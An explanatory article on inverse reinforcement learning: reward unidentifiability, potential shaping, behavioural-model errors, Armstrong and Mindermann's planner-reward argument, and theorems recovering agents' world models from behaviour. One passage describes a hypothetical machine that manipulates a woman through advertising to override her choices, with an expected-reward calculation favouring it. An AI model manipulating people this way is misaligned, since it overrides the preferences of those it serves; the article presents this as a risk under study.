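In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts with a policy, or a record of an agent's actions, and looks for the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to help explain how people and animals learn, and to infer rewards that engineers could give to machines. Engineers have since inferred rewards from driving demonstrations and used them to guide self-driving vehicles in places the demonstrations did not cover.

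To infer a reward from a policy, the observer needs a behavioural model, a rule for how a reward produces behaviour. The simplest rule is that the agent always takes the best action available.

### Many rewards for one rational agent

A reward of zero for every action in every state can explain any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats every alternative by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the observer, and nothing in the data supports it.

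Time creates a less obvious ambiguity. The watering robot now has a perfect sensor, so it always knows whether the soil is dry or damp. The soil is damp the next morning if the robot waters and dry if it waits. The penalties are still 1 for leaving dry soil unwatered and 0.4 for watering damp soil. The robot's discount factor γ is 0.5, so it values a reward tomorrow half as much as the same reward today. Its best policy is to water dry soil and leave damp soil alone.

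Now assign any number Φ(s) to each state s, and define a new reward

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where a is the action and s′ is the state on the next morning. Engineers call Φ a potential and the change potential shaping. With Φ(dry) = 0 and Φ(damp) = 2, the robot's rewards become:

| Soil today | Action | Soil tomorrow | R | R′ | Long-run value under R | Long-run value under R′ |
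|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | water | damp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dry | wait | dry | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| damp | water | damp | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| damp | wait | dry | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The long-run value is today's reward plus half of what the robot can earn from tomorrow onwards. On damp mornings, R′ gives watering a higher immediate reward than waiting (−1.4 against −2). But watering leaves the soil damp again, and under R′ a damp morning is worth 2 less than a dry one, which lowers the long-run value of watering by 1. Waiting therefore still has the higher long-run value, by the same 0.4 as under R. An observer can't tell whether the robot minds wasting water, or dislikes damp soil and enjoys moistening dry soil.

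Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The added terms cancel along any sequence of states, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, so every plan from that state gains or loses the same amount.

The ambiguity is even wider for optimal agents. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an optimal policy is compatible with every reward function that makes the same actions best in each state. The robot would behave identically if its penalty for watering damp soil were 40 instead of 0.4.

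### Ambiguity that more environments remove

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change how the agent ranks its policies. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), call this representational unidentifiability and treat it as superficial. They call the rest experimental, because it arises from watching the agent in too few environments.

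An observer can measure the robot's penalty for wasting water, relative to its penalty for leaving a pot dry, by experiment. Suppose the observer covers the sensor and sets the probability p that a pot is dry, and the robot knows p. The robot waters when p is above its threshold of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.286. The observer tries p = 0.5, and the robot waters. It then waits at 0.25 and waters at 0.375. Each trial halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so ten trials locate it to within a thousandth, which gives the ratio of the two penalties almost exactly.

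Amin and Singh prove that a learner that can choose the environments in which it observes an agent needs only log(d/ε) of them, up to a constant factor, to estimate the agent's reward, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. They also give a greedy algorithm that chooses each environment to shrink the set of possible rewards as much as possible. In a simple maze, their method did much better than methods that observe the agent in a single environment.

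All this depends on the robot acting optimally in every trial and on the observer knowing what the robot believes about p. Behaviour also leaves an agent's world model ambiguous, an ambiguity that *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats as a separate problem.

### Agents that make random mistakes

People don't always take the best action. A common behavioural model, Boltzmann rationality, lets the agent err at random but makes costly errors rarer than cheap ones. If Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, the agent chooses a with probability

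$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s,b)}} .$$

The agent makes fewer mistakes as β increases. With β = 2, the watering robot waters on 88 per cent of mornings when the soil is dry and refrains on 69 per cent of mornings when it is damp.

These mistakes reveal how strongly the robot prefers the right action. The log odds of the right action are 2 on dry mornings and 0.8 on damp ones, and dividing by β gives the long-run loss from each error, 1 and 0.4. A robot that never erred would reveal only which action it thought better. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, in the observed environment, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines how the agent would rank all policies, while an optimal policy usually determines only which ones rank first.

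Two kinds of ambiguity remain for the Boltzmann-rational agent. One is potential shaping. The other arises when an action has an uncertain outcome, because only the average reward affects behaviour. Suppose the robot's pump fails one time in ten and the soil stays dry. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 9 for failure. A robot that wants damp soil and a robot that wants pump failures therefore behave alike in that house.

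Maximum-causal-entropy agents have exactly the same two ambiguities. Such an agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its choices random. Skalse and Abate suggest the model might suit people who avoid plans that a small mistake would ruin. For example, someone might take a slow direct train because the faster route has several connections they could miss.

Recent work has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, and still finds the reward identifiable only up to shaping and up to changes in situations the agent has zero probability of reaching. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) discusses two conventions for picking one reward from the compatible set, one from econometrics and one from machine learning.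 Economists often set the reward of one action to zero in every state. If the observer sets the watering robot's reward for "wait" to zero, the rewards that fit are 1.5 for watering dry soil and 0.1 for watering damp soil. The second is positive, although the robot's actual reward for watering damp soil is −0.4. The convention gives correct predictions in this environment, but an observer who read its numbers as the robot's likes and dislikes would be mistaken.

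Varying the conditions also helps here. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that an observer can recover the reward of an entropy-regularized agent up to a constant by watching the agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. For the watering robot, a shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.6 must give dry and damp soil the same potential, which only adds a constant to every reward.

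### The cost of a wrong behavioural model

Observers usually infer an agent's reward so that they can predict its behaviour or help it in a new environment. A small change in conditions can make a previously harmless ambiguity in that reward serious.

If the watering robot's reward is shaped with potentials of 0 for dry soil and 20 for damp soil, the shaped reward fits its behaviour at γ = 0.5 as well as the original does. At γ = 0.6, the original still favours watering dry soil, but under the shaped reward the best policy is never to water. The shaped reward adds two terms to the original at this discount factor. One is an ordinary shaping term for γ = 0.6, which does not affect which policy is best. The other is a penalty of 0.1 × 20 = 2 every time the soil becomes damp, which outweighs the penalty of 1 a morning for leaving a plant dry. With a potential of 200 for damp soil, the same thing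 happens at γ = 0.51.

To measure how bad such errors can be, Skalse and Abate define a distance between reward functions. They remove the differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, scale both rewards to the same size and take half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that little is lost by pursuing one reward instead of the other. They prove that, whatever policy the observer saw, any change in the discount factor leaves some pairs of rewards compatible with that policy as far apart under the new factor as two rewards can be. The only exception is an environment in which actions have no effect on the next state. The same is true if the transition probabilities change. For example, if the robot's faulty pump is replaced with a perfect one,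 the reward for pump failures no longer gives any reason to water.

These results concern rewards learned in one environment. Observing the agent in several can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently independent environments guarantee that the learned reward will transfer, even when they don't identify the reward completely.

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor has the same problem even when nothing is moved. Suppose the robot discounts at 0.5 and the observer believes it discounts at 0.6. A robot with the original reward and a robot with the shaped one behave identically, so the observer draws the same conclusion about both. At 0.6, the two rewards have opposite optimal actions on dry soil, so the conclusion must be wrong about at least one robot. The problem remains if the conclusion is judged at 0.5, because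 the observer's method can't distinguish rewards that differ by a shaping for 0.6, and some of those rewards have conflicting optimal actions at 0.5.

Even if the assumed discount factor is arbitrarily close to the true one, the distance between the inferred reward and the real one can reach 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between them. Psychologists have evidence that people discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls as the delay grows, but all three standard models use a constant rate.

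Other modelling errors do less damage. If the observer assumes β = 1 when it is really 2, they infer losses of 2 and 0.8 from the robot's mistakes instead of 1 and 0.4, but the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model that always preserves the whole ranking, and that a wrong α is the only such error in the entropy model. An observer who needs only the optimal policies can use the Boltzmann model for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. The model of a perfectly optimal agent is not robust to any error.

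Even with the right model, small errors in measuring the policy can lead an observer to infer the wrong rewards. If we divide all the watering robot's rewards by a thousand, it waters dry soil on 50.05 per cent of dry mornings. If we also reverse their signs, it does so on about 49.93 per cent. An observer would need millions of mornings to be sure which set of rewards the robot had. Skalse and Abate show that every continuous behavioural model has this weakness, but they add that their proof uses rewards very close to zero, which real agents are unlikely to have.

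That caveat applies in part to the discount results too. They describe the worst case over all possible rewards, including a potential of 200 for damp soil, and an observer may have good reason to rule such rewards out. Skalse and Abate discuss restrictions of this kind and find that most of their analysis still holds. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and improving the models reduced those errors. So improving the behavioural model seems worth the effort, even though no theorem guarantees that a small error in the model will cause only a small error in the inferred reward.

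### The planner-reward pair

So far the observer has known, at least roughly, how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. In their setting the observer knows the whole policy π and wants to split it into a reward function R and a planner p, with p(R) = π. They call any such pair compatible with the policy.

Suppose a woman always picks coffee over tea, both at breakfast and at ten at night. She sleeps badly after the late cup and complains about it the next morning. Most people would say she likes coffee and wants to sleep, but orders the late cup out of habit. Someone else might say she wants to lie awake, or that she strongly prefers tea but always fails to choose it.

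The paper's first theorem is that her behaviour rules out none of these views. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is one line long, because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy is enough. Conversely, any planner that can produce the policy does so for some reward. Observing her behaviour therefore doesn't constrain the reward, and it constrains the planner very little.

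Amin and Singh's remedy fails here because, if the observer takes the woman to new cafés in new cities, her choices there are also part of her policy, and a planner that ignores the reward can output those too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as a third kind of unidentifiability. It arises when the agent may be irrational, and no number of environments is guaranteed to remove it.

The practical question is how badly a helper could do by acting on the wrong reward. Let V be the total reward a policy can expect to collect, so that the regret of a policy π under a reward R is Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R), where V*(R) is the most that any policy could collect. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017): whatever policy the helper follows,

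$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi',\,R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function it can't rule out gives that policy at least half the maximum possible regret, where regret is the reward lost by not making the best choice. Suppose the helper brings the woman one drink, and her rewards for coffee and tea can each be anything from −1 to 1. The maximum regret is 2, when the helper brings a drink worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If the helper brings coffee, the regret may be 2, because she may value coffee at −1 and tea at 1. If it tosses a coin, the expected regret is at most 1, and it is exactly 1 when one drink is worth 1 and the other −1. Without some assumption about her planner, her lifelong record of ordering coffee doesn't help the helper choose the drink.

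The ambiguity is more worrying if the helper can also change her behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can override a person's choices, for example through manipulative advertising. Suppose advertisements make the woman switch to tea. Everything she does is consistent with her still being rational and now wanting tea, but also with her wanting coffee as much as ever and the advertisements having overridden her judgement.

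A machine that gives the first account a probability of only 1 per cent may still advertise. Suppose her coffee yields a reward of 0.5 a day. Tea after the advertisements yields 0.499 by her original reward, or 1 if her wants have really changed. The expected reward from advertising is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499, or about 0.504, slightly more than the 0.5 from leaving her alone.

### Why simplicity does not select the reasonable pair

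A result that allows every hypothesis usually matters less once we prefer simple hypotheses to complicated ones. A simplicity prior does this by weighting each planner-reward pair in proportion to 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of the pair's shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such a prior still doesn't favour "she likes coffee, wants to sleep and has a habit" over stranger accounts.

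1. Every compatible pair contains the policy. Given p and R, a short extra instruction ("apply p to R") produces π. So no compatible pair can have a description much shorter than the policy's own.
2. Three pairs can be built from the policy with a few more instructions. In the first, the planner ignores the reward and outputs π, and the reward is zero everywhere. In the second, the planner takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for every other. In the third, the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for each prescribed action and 0 for every other.
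3. These pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the policy, which puts them among the shortest of all compatible pairs.
4. The reasonable pair contains more information than the policy, because it also specifies which of the agent's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Its description should therefore be longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs degenerate. In the first, the woman has no preferences. In the second, she is perfectly rational and wants everything she gets, including the late coffee and the bad night. In the third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and always fails to get it. If she only ever chose between two drinks, the second pair would be close to what an ordinary onlooker would say, but it goes wrong because it assumes she never makes mistakes.

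If the reasonable pair were 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, the prior would make it about 10³⁰ times less likely. More data would not correct this, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

A fourth rival reverses both the planner and the reward. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward it receives and then does what p would do. Given −R, it reverses the sign back and outputs p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) has the same policy as (p, R). In the coffee drinker's case, this pair describes a woman who hates coffee and loves sleepless nights, but systematically pursues the reverse of what she wants. A helper that believed this account would do her as much harm as it could. The description of (−p, −R) is at most two sign changes longer than that of (p, R), so simplicity can't separate this account from the reasonable one by more than a few bits,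 even if the reasonable pair is as short as a pair can be.

### Where the argument is only semi-formal

The length of a description depends on the programming language, and a suitably contrived language can give any chosen pair the shortest description. Complexity differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like.

Armstrong and Mindermann address this with a condition on the language used to describe planner-reward pairs. They list the operations that the argument needs, such as applying a planner to a reward, taking a maximum and changing two signs. They call a language c-reasonable if turning any compatible pair into a degenerate or negated one never adds more than c bits. For such languages, they prove that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair and that the negated pair is within c bits of the original.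 They cannot prove that a language with a small c is the right one for judging hypotheses about people, and they note that the general question of what makes a language reasonable has long been open. Still, each operation takes only a few lines in ordinary programming languages, so anyone who rejects the result by choosing a different language has to explain why a sign change takes many bits in that language.

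Step 4 is weaker. The paper labels it a conjecture, and it can't be a theorem while "reasonable" means "in agreement with human judgement". One of the three arguments for it is that human bias is very detailed. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong the effect is for each product. This shows that the pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy, which already includes what the person would pay in every case.

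The second argument addresses that gap. People disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and subjects in a study by Slovic and Tversky disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, though some changed their minds after hearing arguments. The policy doesn't determine which judge is right, so any particular pair involves extra choices. It is hard to say how many bits these choices take. Picking one of a thousand equally good accounts of a person takes only ten bits, while specifying thousands of independent judgements about separate decisions would take thousands. The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple rule without finding one, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as an indication, not a proof.

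Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. A penalty for running time would not exclude all the degenerate pairs. The second pair has to run the policy once for every available action, but the first does not, and the others can avoid these repeated runs if the planner can read the reward's source code and recognize the policy inside it. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails because each degenerate pair has a trivial component. Requiring the two components to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow patchworks of them, such as one that describes a woman as having no preferences before noon and getting exactly what she wants afterwards.

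### The objection from modular programs

A commenter under Armstrong's 2020 post on learning preferences thought simplicity had been underrated. Programs built from reusable parts are shorter than programs full of copied code, and marking the boundaries between parts adds little length. The commenter's example was a hockey game in which the teams change ends before the second period. If a description stores which goal each team is attacking separately from how the team plays, only that item has to change, whereas a description without this division has to repeat all the play. On this view, a search for short programs would discover preferences by itself, for the same reasons that people find the concept useful.

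Armstrong replied that the best way to divide an agent for compression is unlikely to be the best way to separate its preferences from everything else. People have a theory of mind that makes some divisions seem natural, and those divisions might not be simple for a machine without one. He added that they might be, and that this was worth investigating empirically.

The objection is a good one against step 4. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour consists of a planner and a reward, then the reasonable pair is about as short as the policy, and the claim that it is much longer is false. But the first three steps don't depend on that claim. The degenerate pairs are still within a few bits of the minimum, so the reasonable pair is only about as short as they are.

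The hockey example has the same limitation. A short program might well store one item that changes when the teams switch ends. That item could be the goal a team wants to score in, or it could be the goal the team wants to avoid, combined with a planner that always aims at what the team wants to avoid. Compression can separate the stored item from the planner without showing which of them holds the preference, or whether that preference is for or against.

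### Assumptions that would settle the matter

Later work has mostly tried to supply the missing assumptions. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning an agent's biases from data. One version assumed the agent was close to noisily rational, then adjusted a flexible planner to fit its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann called this a promising first try, while Skalse and Abate report that it ran into significant practical difficulties. The 2026 identification results for shaping avoid the problem by assuming the agent is optimal apart from a known kind of randomness.

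People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes. The theorem applies to them as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. For the coffee drinker, one such assumption is that she gets less reward on mornings when she complains than on mornings when she doesn't. In all three degenerate pairs, she gets the same reward every morning, and in the negated pair she gets more on the mornings when she complains, so the assumption rules out all four. Her behaviour can't justify the assumption, though, because a woman who enjoyed bad nights and complained about them for pleasure would behave in exactly the same way.

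## Theorems on recovering beliefs and world models from behaviour

The theorems on preferences assume the observer knows what the agent expects its actions to do. Theorems on beliefs usually take the agent's goal as known and derive what it must expect. The observer has to hold either beliefs or preferences fixed, because a change in one can exactly cancel the effect on behaviour of a change in the other.

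### A belief and a preference that cancel

A bettor can win the same prize by betting on rain or on dry weather tomorrow, and she chooses rain. She may give rain a probability of 0.6 and value the prize equally in any weather, which makes the two bets worth 0.6 and 0.4 to her. Or she may give rain a probability of 0.5 and value winnings 1.5 times as much on a wet day, which makes them worth 0.75 and 0.5. In both cases the rain bet is worth 1.5 times as much to her as the other, and her choice between any two bets on the weather would be the same in either case, whatever the stakes.

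In general, suppose a bet pays x_w in weather w, the bettor gives that weather probability P(w), and v(x_w, w) is what the payment is then worth to her. For any other probabilities Q(w) that don't rule out a possible weather,

$$\sum_w P(w)\,v(x_w,w) \;=\; \sum_w Q(w)\left[\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}\,v(x_w,w)\right].$$

The bracketed term is a new set of values. Someone with beliefs Q and these values ranks every bet as the original bettor does.

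Lotteries with known odds don't separate the two accounts. We can offer the bettor a draw from an urn in which a share q of the balls win the prize, and find the q at which she is indifferent between the draw and the rain bet. If she thinks the probability of rain is 0.6 and values the prize equally in all weather, q is 0.6. If she thinks the probability is 0.5 and values a wet-day prize 1.5 times as much as a dry-day one, the rain bet is worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the draw is worth q × (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.25q, so q is again 0.6. The extra value of wet days affects both bets, because she may also collect the urn's prize on a wet day.

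Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency acts as if maximizing expected utility, with a single set of probabilities. The probabilities are unique only if the utility of a prize doesn't depend on the state of the world in which the person receives it. One of his axioms partly enforces this by requiring people to rank prizes in the same order in every state. That excludes someone who prefers an umbrella to an ice cream only when it rains, but not someone for whom rain makes every prize 1.5 times as valuable, since her ranking never changes. If she believes the probability of rain is 0.5, Savage's theorem assigns her a probability of 0.6.

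The same ambiguity applies to the watering robot. If we halve its odds of dry soil after every sensor reading and double its penalty for leaving a dry plant unwatered, its probability of dry soil falls from 0.9 to about 0.82 after a "dry" reading and from 0.2 to about 0.11 after a "damp" one, but it acts as before. A new sensor reading wouldn't distinguish the changed robot from the original, because the two changes cancel at every probability, not just the ones above.

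### Switching points

An observer who already knows the agent's preferences avoids the problem. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem of this kind in 2024, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains it with an agent that chooses between two treatments and wants only to cure the patient. Suppose the agent thinks that treatment A cures with probability 0.9 if a hidden variable is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0, and that treatment B cures with probability 0.5 in either case. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α and tells the agent α but not the result. The agent prefers A when

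$$0.9\,\alpha + 0.2\,(1-\alpha) > 0.5,$$

which means when α is above 3/7. The experimenter raises α gradually and sees the agent switch from B to A at about 0.43.

One switching point gives one equation, which is not enough to determine the agent's three estimates. The agent would switch at the same point if it thought that A cured with probability 0.7 when the hidden variable is 1 and 0.35 when it is 0. To get the missing equations, the experimenter can fix the hidden variable at 1, replace B with a treatment that cures with a known probability q, and vary q. The agent switches at q = 0.9, which is its estimate for A when the variable is 1. Fixing the variable at 0 gives 0.2 in the same way. With those two estimates, the original switch at 3/7 gives 0.5 for treatment B.

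We can't solve these equations without knowing the agent's utility. If the agent thought that B cured with probability 0.6, but disliked B's side effects as much as losing a 0.1 chance of a cure, it would also switch at 3/7.

The theorem covers environments described by a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An intervention replaces the value of a variable with a chosen function of it, such as a constant, or hides some variables from the agent. The agent knows which intervention is in force. If its regret is at most δ under every such intervention, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the utility. With zero regret, an observer can recover exactly which of these variables cause which, and their joint distribution. For small δ, the error in the model grows linearly with δ. The result holds for almost all environments that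 meet some regularity conditions. The exceptions involve coincidences, such as two causal effects that cancel exactly.

The assumption about regret is demanding. As Levine points out, a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will chill a room that is already too cold. The thermostat works only while everything around it stays the same, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score, so the agent never has to think through a chain of consequences.

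### Either-or goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act over many steps. The environment has finitely many states and actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. The agent sees the state and receives a goal, which is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest list.

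The agent only has to be competent and need not satisfy Savage's axioms. Competent here means that, for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 has to succeed at least 40 per cent of the time.

Suppose the watering robot accepts such goals, and its pump moistens dry soil with probability 0.7. The observer gives it a goal with two alternatives:

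- water now, and then have at most k successes in ten attempts to moisten dry soil;
- wait now, and then have more than k successes in ten attempts.

The robot can't influence how often the pump works. It can only choose which alternative to bet on, and its first action shows its choice. When k is 6, the chance of at most k successes is 0.35, so the best first action is to wait. When k is 7, that chance is 0.62, so the best first action is to water. An observer who raises k step by step sees the robot switch at 7 and estimates the pump's success rate as 7/10.

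With δ = 0.5, the robot may bet on an alternative that is only half as likely as the other, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. More attempts narrow the range. If P is the true transition probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.1. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, so a depth of 101 allows fifty attempts. The bound is also 0.1 for a very unreliable agent, with δ = 0.99, if it meets its low standard up to a depth of 5,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01, with the same n and δ as in the first example, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may contain almost no information about such an event. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

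The proof assumes competence only at the n or so either-or goals that the observer asks about. But it also assumes that the agent wants to achieve the goal it was given and cares about nothing else. This assumption corresponds to the known utility in the 2024 theorem. Suppose a robot knew that its pump worked 70 per cent of the time but valued success in the "more than k" alternative three times as much as success in the other. It would switch at 8, and the observer would overestimate the pump's reliability. Richens and colleagues describe their result, in which the observer infers the environment from the policy and the goal, as a counterpart to inverse reinforcement learning.

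### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next state, such as "have damp soil tomorrow", its policy places no bound on any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. A perfect agent with such goals needs to know only which action is best for each set of target states. Any list of best actions fits an environment in which all actions have the same effects, because every action is then tied for best. In that environment, the chance of damp soil tomorrow could be anything from 0 to 1.

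An observer can use the list to compare actions. If the robot waters when told to have damp soil tomorrow, then watering is at least as likely as waiting to produce damp soil. But the observer can't calculate either probability from such comparisons.

The agent that chose between treatments also made one-step decisions, but its beliefs were recoverable because the experimenter varied α by known amounts, which provided a scale for measuring the agent's estimates. In the theorem about many-step goals, nobody alters the environment, and the number of successes in repeated attempts provides the scale.

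### An experiment with twenty states

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained the agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each length. To recover the transition probabilities, they used a simpler goal, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures.

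For the agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in a recovered probability was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.031 with goals up to depth 200. Increasing the depth to 600 did not reduce the error further. For the agents with 500 steps, greater depth reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still worked because their average regret was low.

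These agents were model-based, meaning each learned transition probabilities from its record and planned with them. An agent that had tried each of the hundred combinations of state and action a hundred times would misjudge a probability of 0.2 by about 0.03 on average. The error of 0.031 is therefore about what we would expect from the agents' own mistakes, and the method seems to have recovered their models almost perfectly. This is a good test of the algorithm, but it doesn't answer the question that motivated the theorem, which was whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one anyway.

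### Agents that randomize or cannot see

The proof of the 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never randomizes and always sees the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some trade-offs.

If the agent may randomize, the observer looks for the value of k at which its more likely first action changes. This works only if δ is below 0.5. Choosing between the two alternatives by coin toss always gives at least half the best possible chance of success, so an agent with δ = 0.5 could do this every time and reveal nothing. Below 0.5 the error still falls as 1/√n, but the bound is looser. For P = 0.5, fifty attempts and δ = 0.4, the bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.09 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

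The extension to agents with poor sensors is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose the watering robot's sensor is stuck on one reading. If the robot waters and waits at random for long enough, it will still make ten attempts to moisten dry soil, although it won't know when. Its first action has to be a bet on how many of those attempts will succeed, and to bet well it has to know how reliable the pump is.

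Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive and explains that it depends on the goals being about the true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals were about what the robot observes, a robot with a stuck sensor could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about soil or pumps. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities an observer could recover in that case. The result might also fail if the agent lost something by taking longer, because acting at random would no longer be the best way to reach dry soil.

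Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The original alternatives each combine many sequences. For example, ten attempts can produce seven successes in 120 different orders. A choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row involves only two sequences. If the pump works with probability 0.3, three successes in a row (probability 0.027) are about as likely as ten failures in a row (0.028), so the agent switches its choice when the ratio of r to s is near 3 to 10. The error falls as (log n)/n, faster than with the original alternatives.

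Competence at these simpler-looking goals is a strange requirement when n is large. A pump that works half the time has about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of fifty successes in a row. The theorem requires the agent to choose correctly between two outcomes that will almost certainly never happen, and nobody could check this by counting its successes. In the original either-or goals, both alternatives have a substantial probability near the switching point.

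### The number of observations needed

These theorems assume the observer has the policy itself. If the agent never randomizes, one query is enough to learn its first action. The observer can therefore find a switching point by halving the range of k with each query, which takes four queries when there are ten attempts and six when there are fifty.

When an agent randomizes, each query returns one sampled action rather than the exact probabilities, so the observer has to estimate them. Levine asks, as an open problem for the 2024 theorem, how many such queries the observer needs to recover the causal model.

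The proof of Cifuentes's theorem gives a rough estimate of how many times to repeat each query. The observer has to find out which of two first actions is more likely, but a mistake matters little when they are nearly equally likely. With δ = 0.2 and fifty attempts, repeating each of the six queries about a hundred times would give 95 per cent confidence in a slightly looser bound.

The 2024 theorem is harder to treat this way. Its algorithm solves for some probabilities using others it has already estimated, so errors can build up. The number of samples must also depend on how much the agent's choices matter. Suppose treatment A cured with probability 0.51 or 0.49, and B with probability 0.5. Choosing the wrong treatment would lower the chance of a cure by at most 0.01. An agent allowed a regret of 0.01 could then always choose at random, and no number of samples would locate the switching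 point.

### Three kinds of world model

An observer who recovers "the agent's world model" by these methods could mean any of three things:

- **The environment's true dynamics.** The observer has to assume that the agent is competent at known goals in the real environment.
- **The model that the agent acts as if it holds.** The observer has to assume that the agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to that model, whether or not the model is accurate.
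- **A representation inside the agent.** No assumption in these theorems is enough to establish this.

Suppose the robot's pump works with probability 0.7, but the robot acts as if it worked with probability 0.9. In the ten-attempt test it switches at 9, and the algorithm gives an estimate of 0.9. An observer who assumes the robot is competent will wrongly conclude that the pump works about 90 per cent of the time. The robot isn't competent, because when k is 8, for instance, it bets on nine or more successes, which has a true probability of 0.15, although it could have bet on an alternative with a probability of 0.85.

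An observer who assumes only that the robot acts consistently with its own model will correctly conclude that the robot expects the pump to work 90 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues show that their theorem also holds in this case, with the same error bound. The robot's answers are the same under both assumptions, so the observer can't use them to choose between the assumptions, but could do so by testing the pump.

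Richens and colleagues note that a method like Savage's may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts entirely at random. Such an agent has learned nothing about its environment, so being able to assign beliefs to an agent may not be evidence that it has learned. Competence does show that the agent's policy contains information about the environment, and an observer can measure competence, at least for goals that the agent sometimes achieves.

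Neither assumption concerns the robot's internal structure. It might store the number 0.7 and calculate the odds for each goal, or it might store a table of the right first action for each k. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Levine makes the same point about the 2024 theorem.

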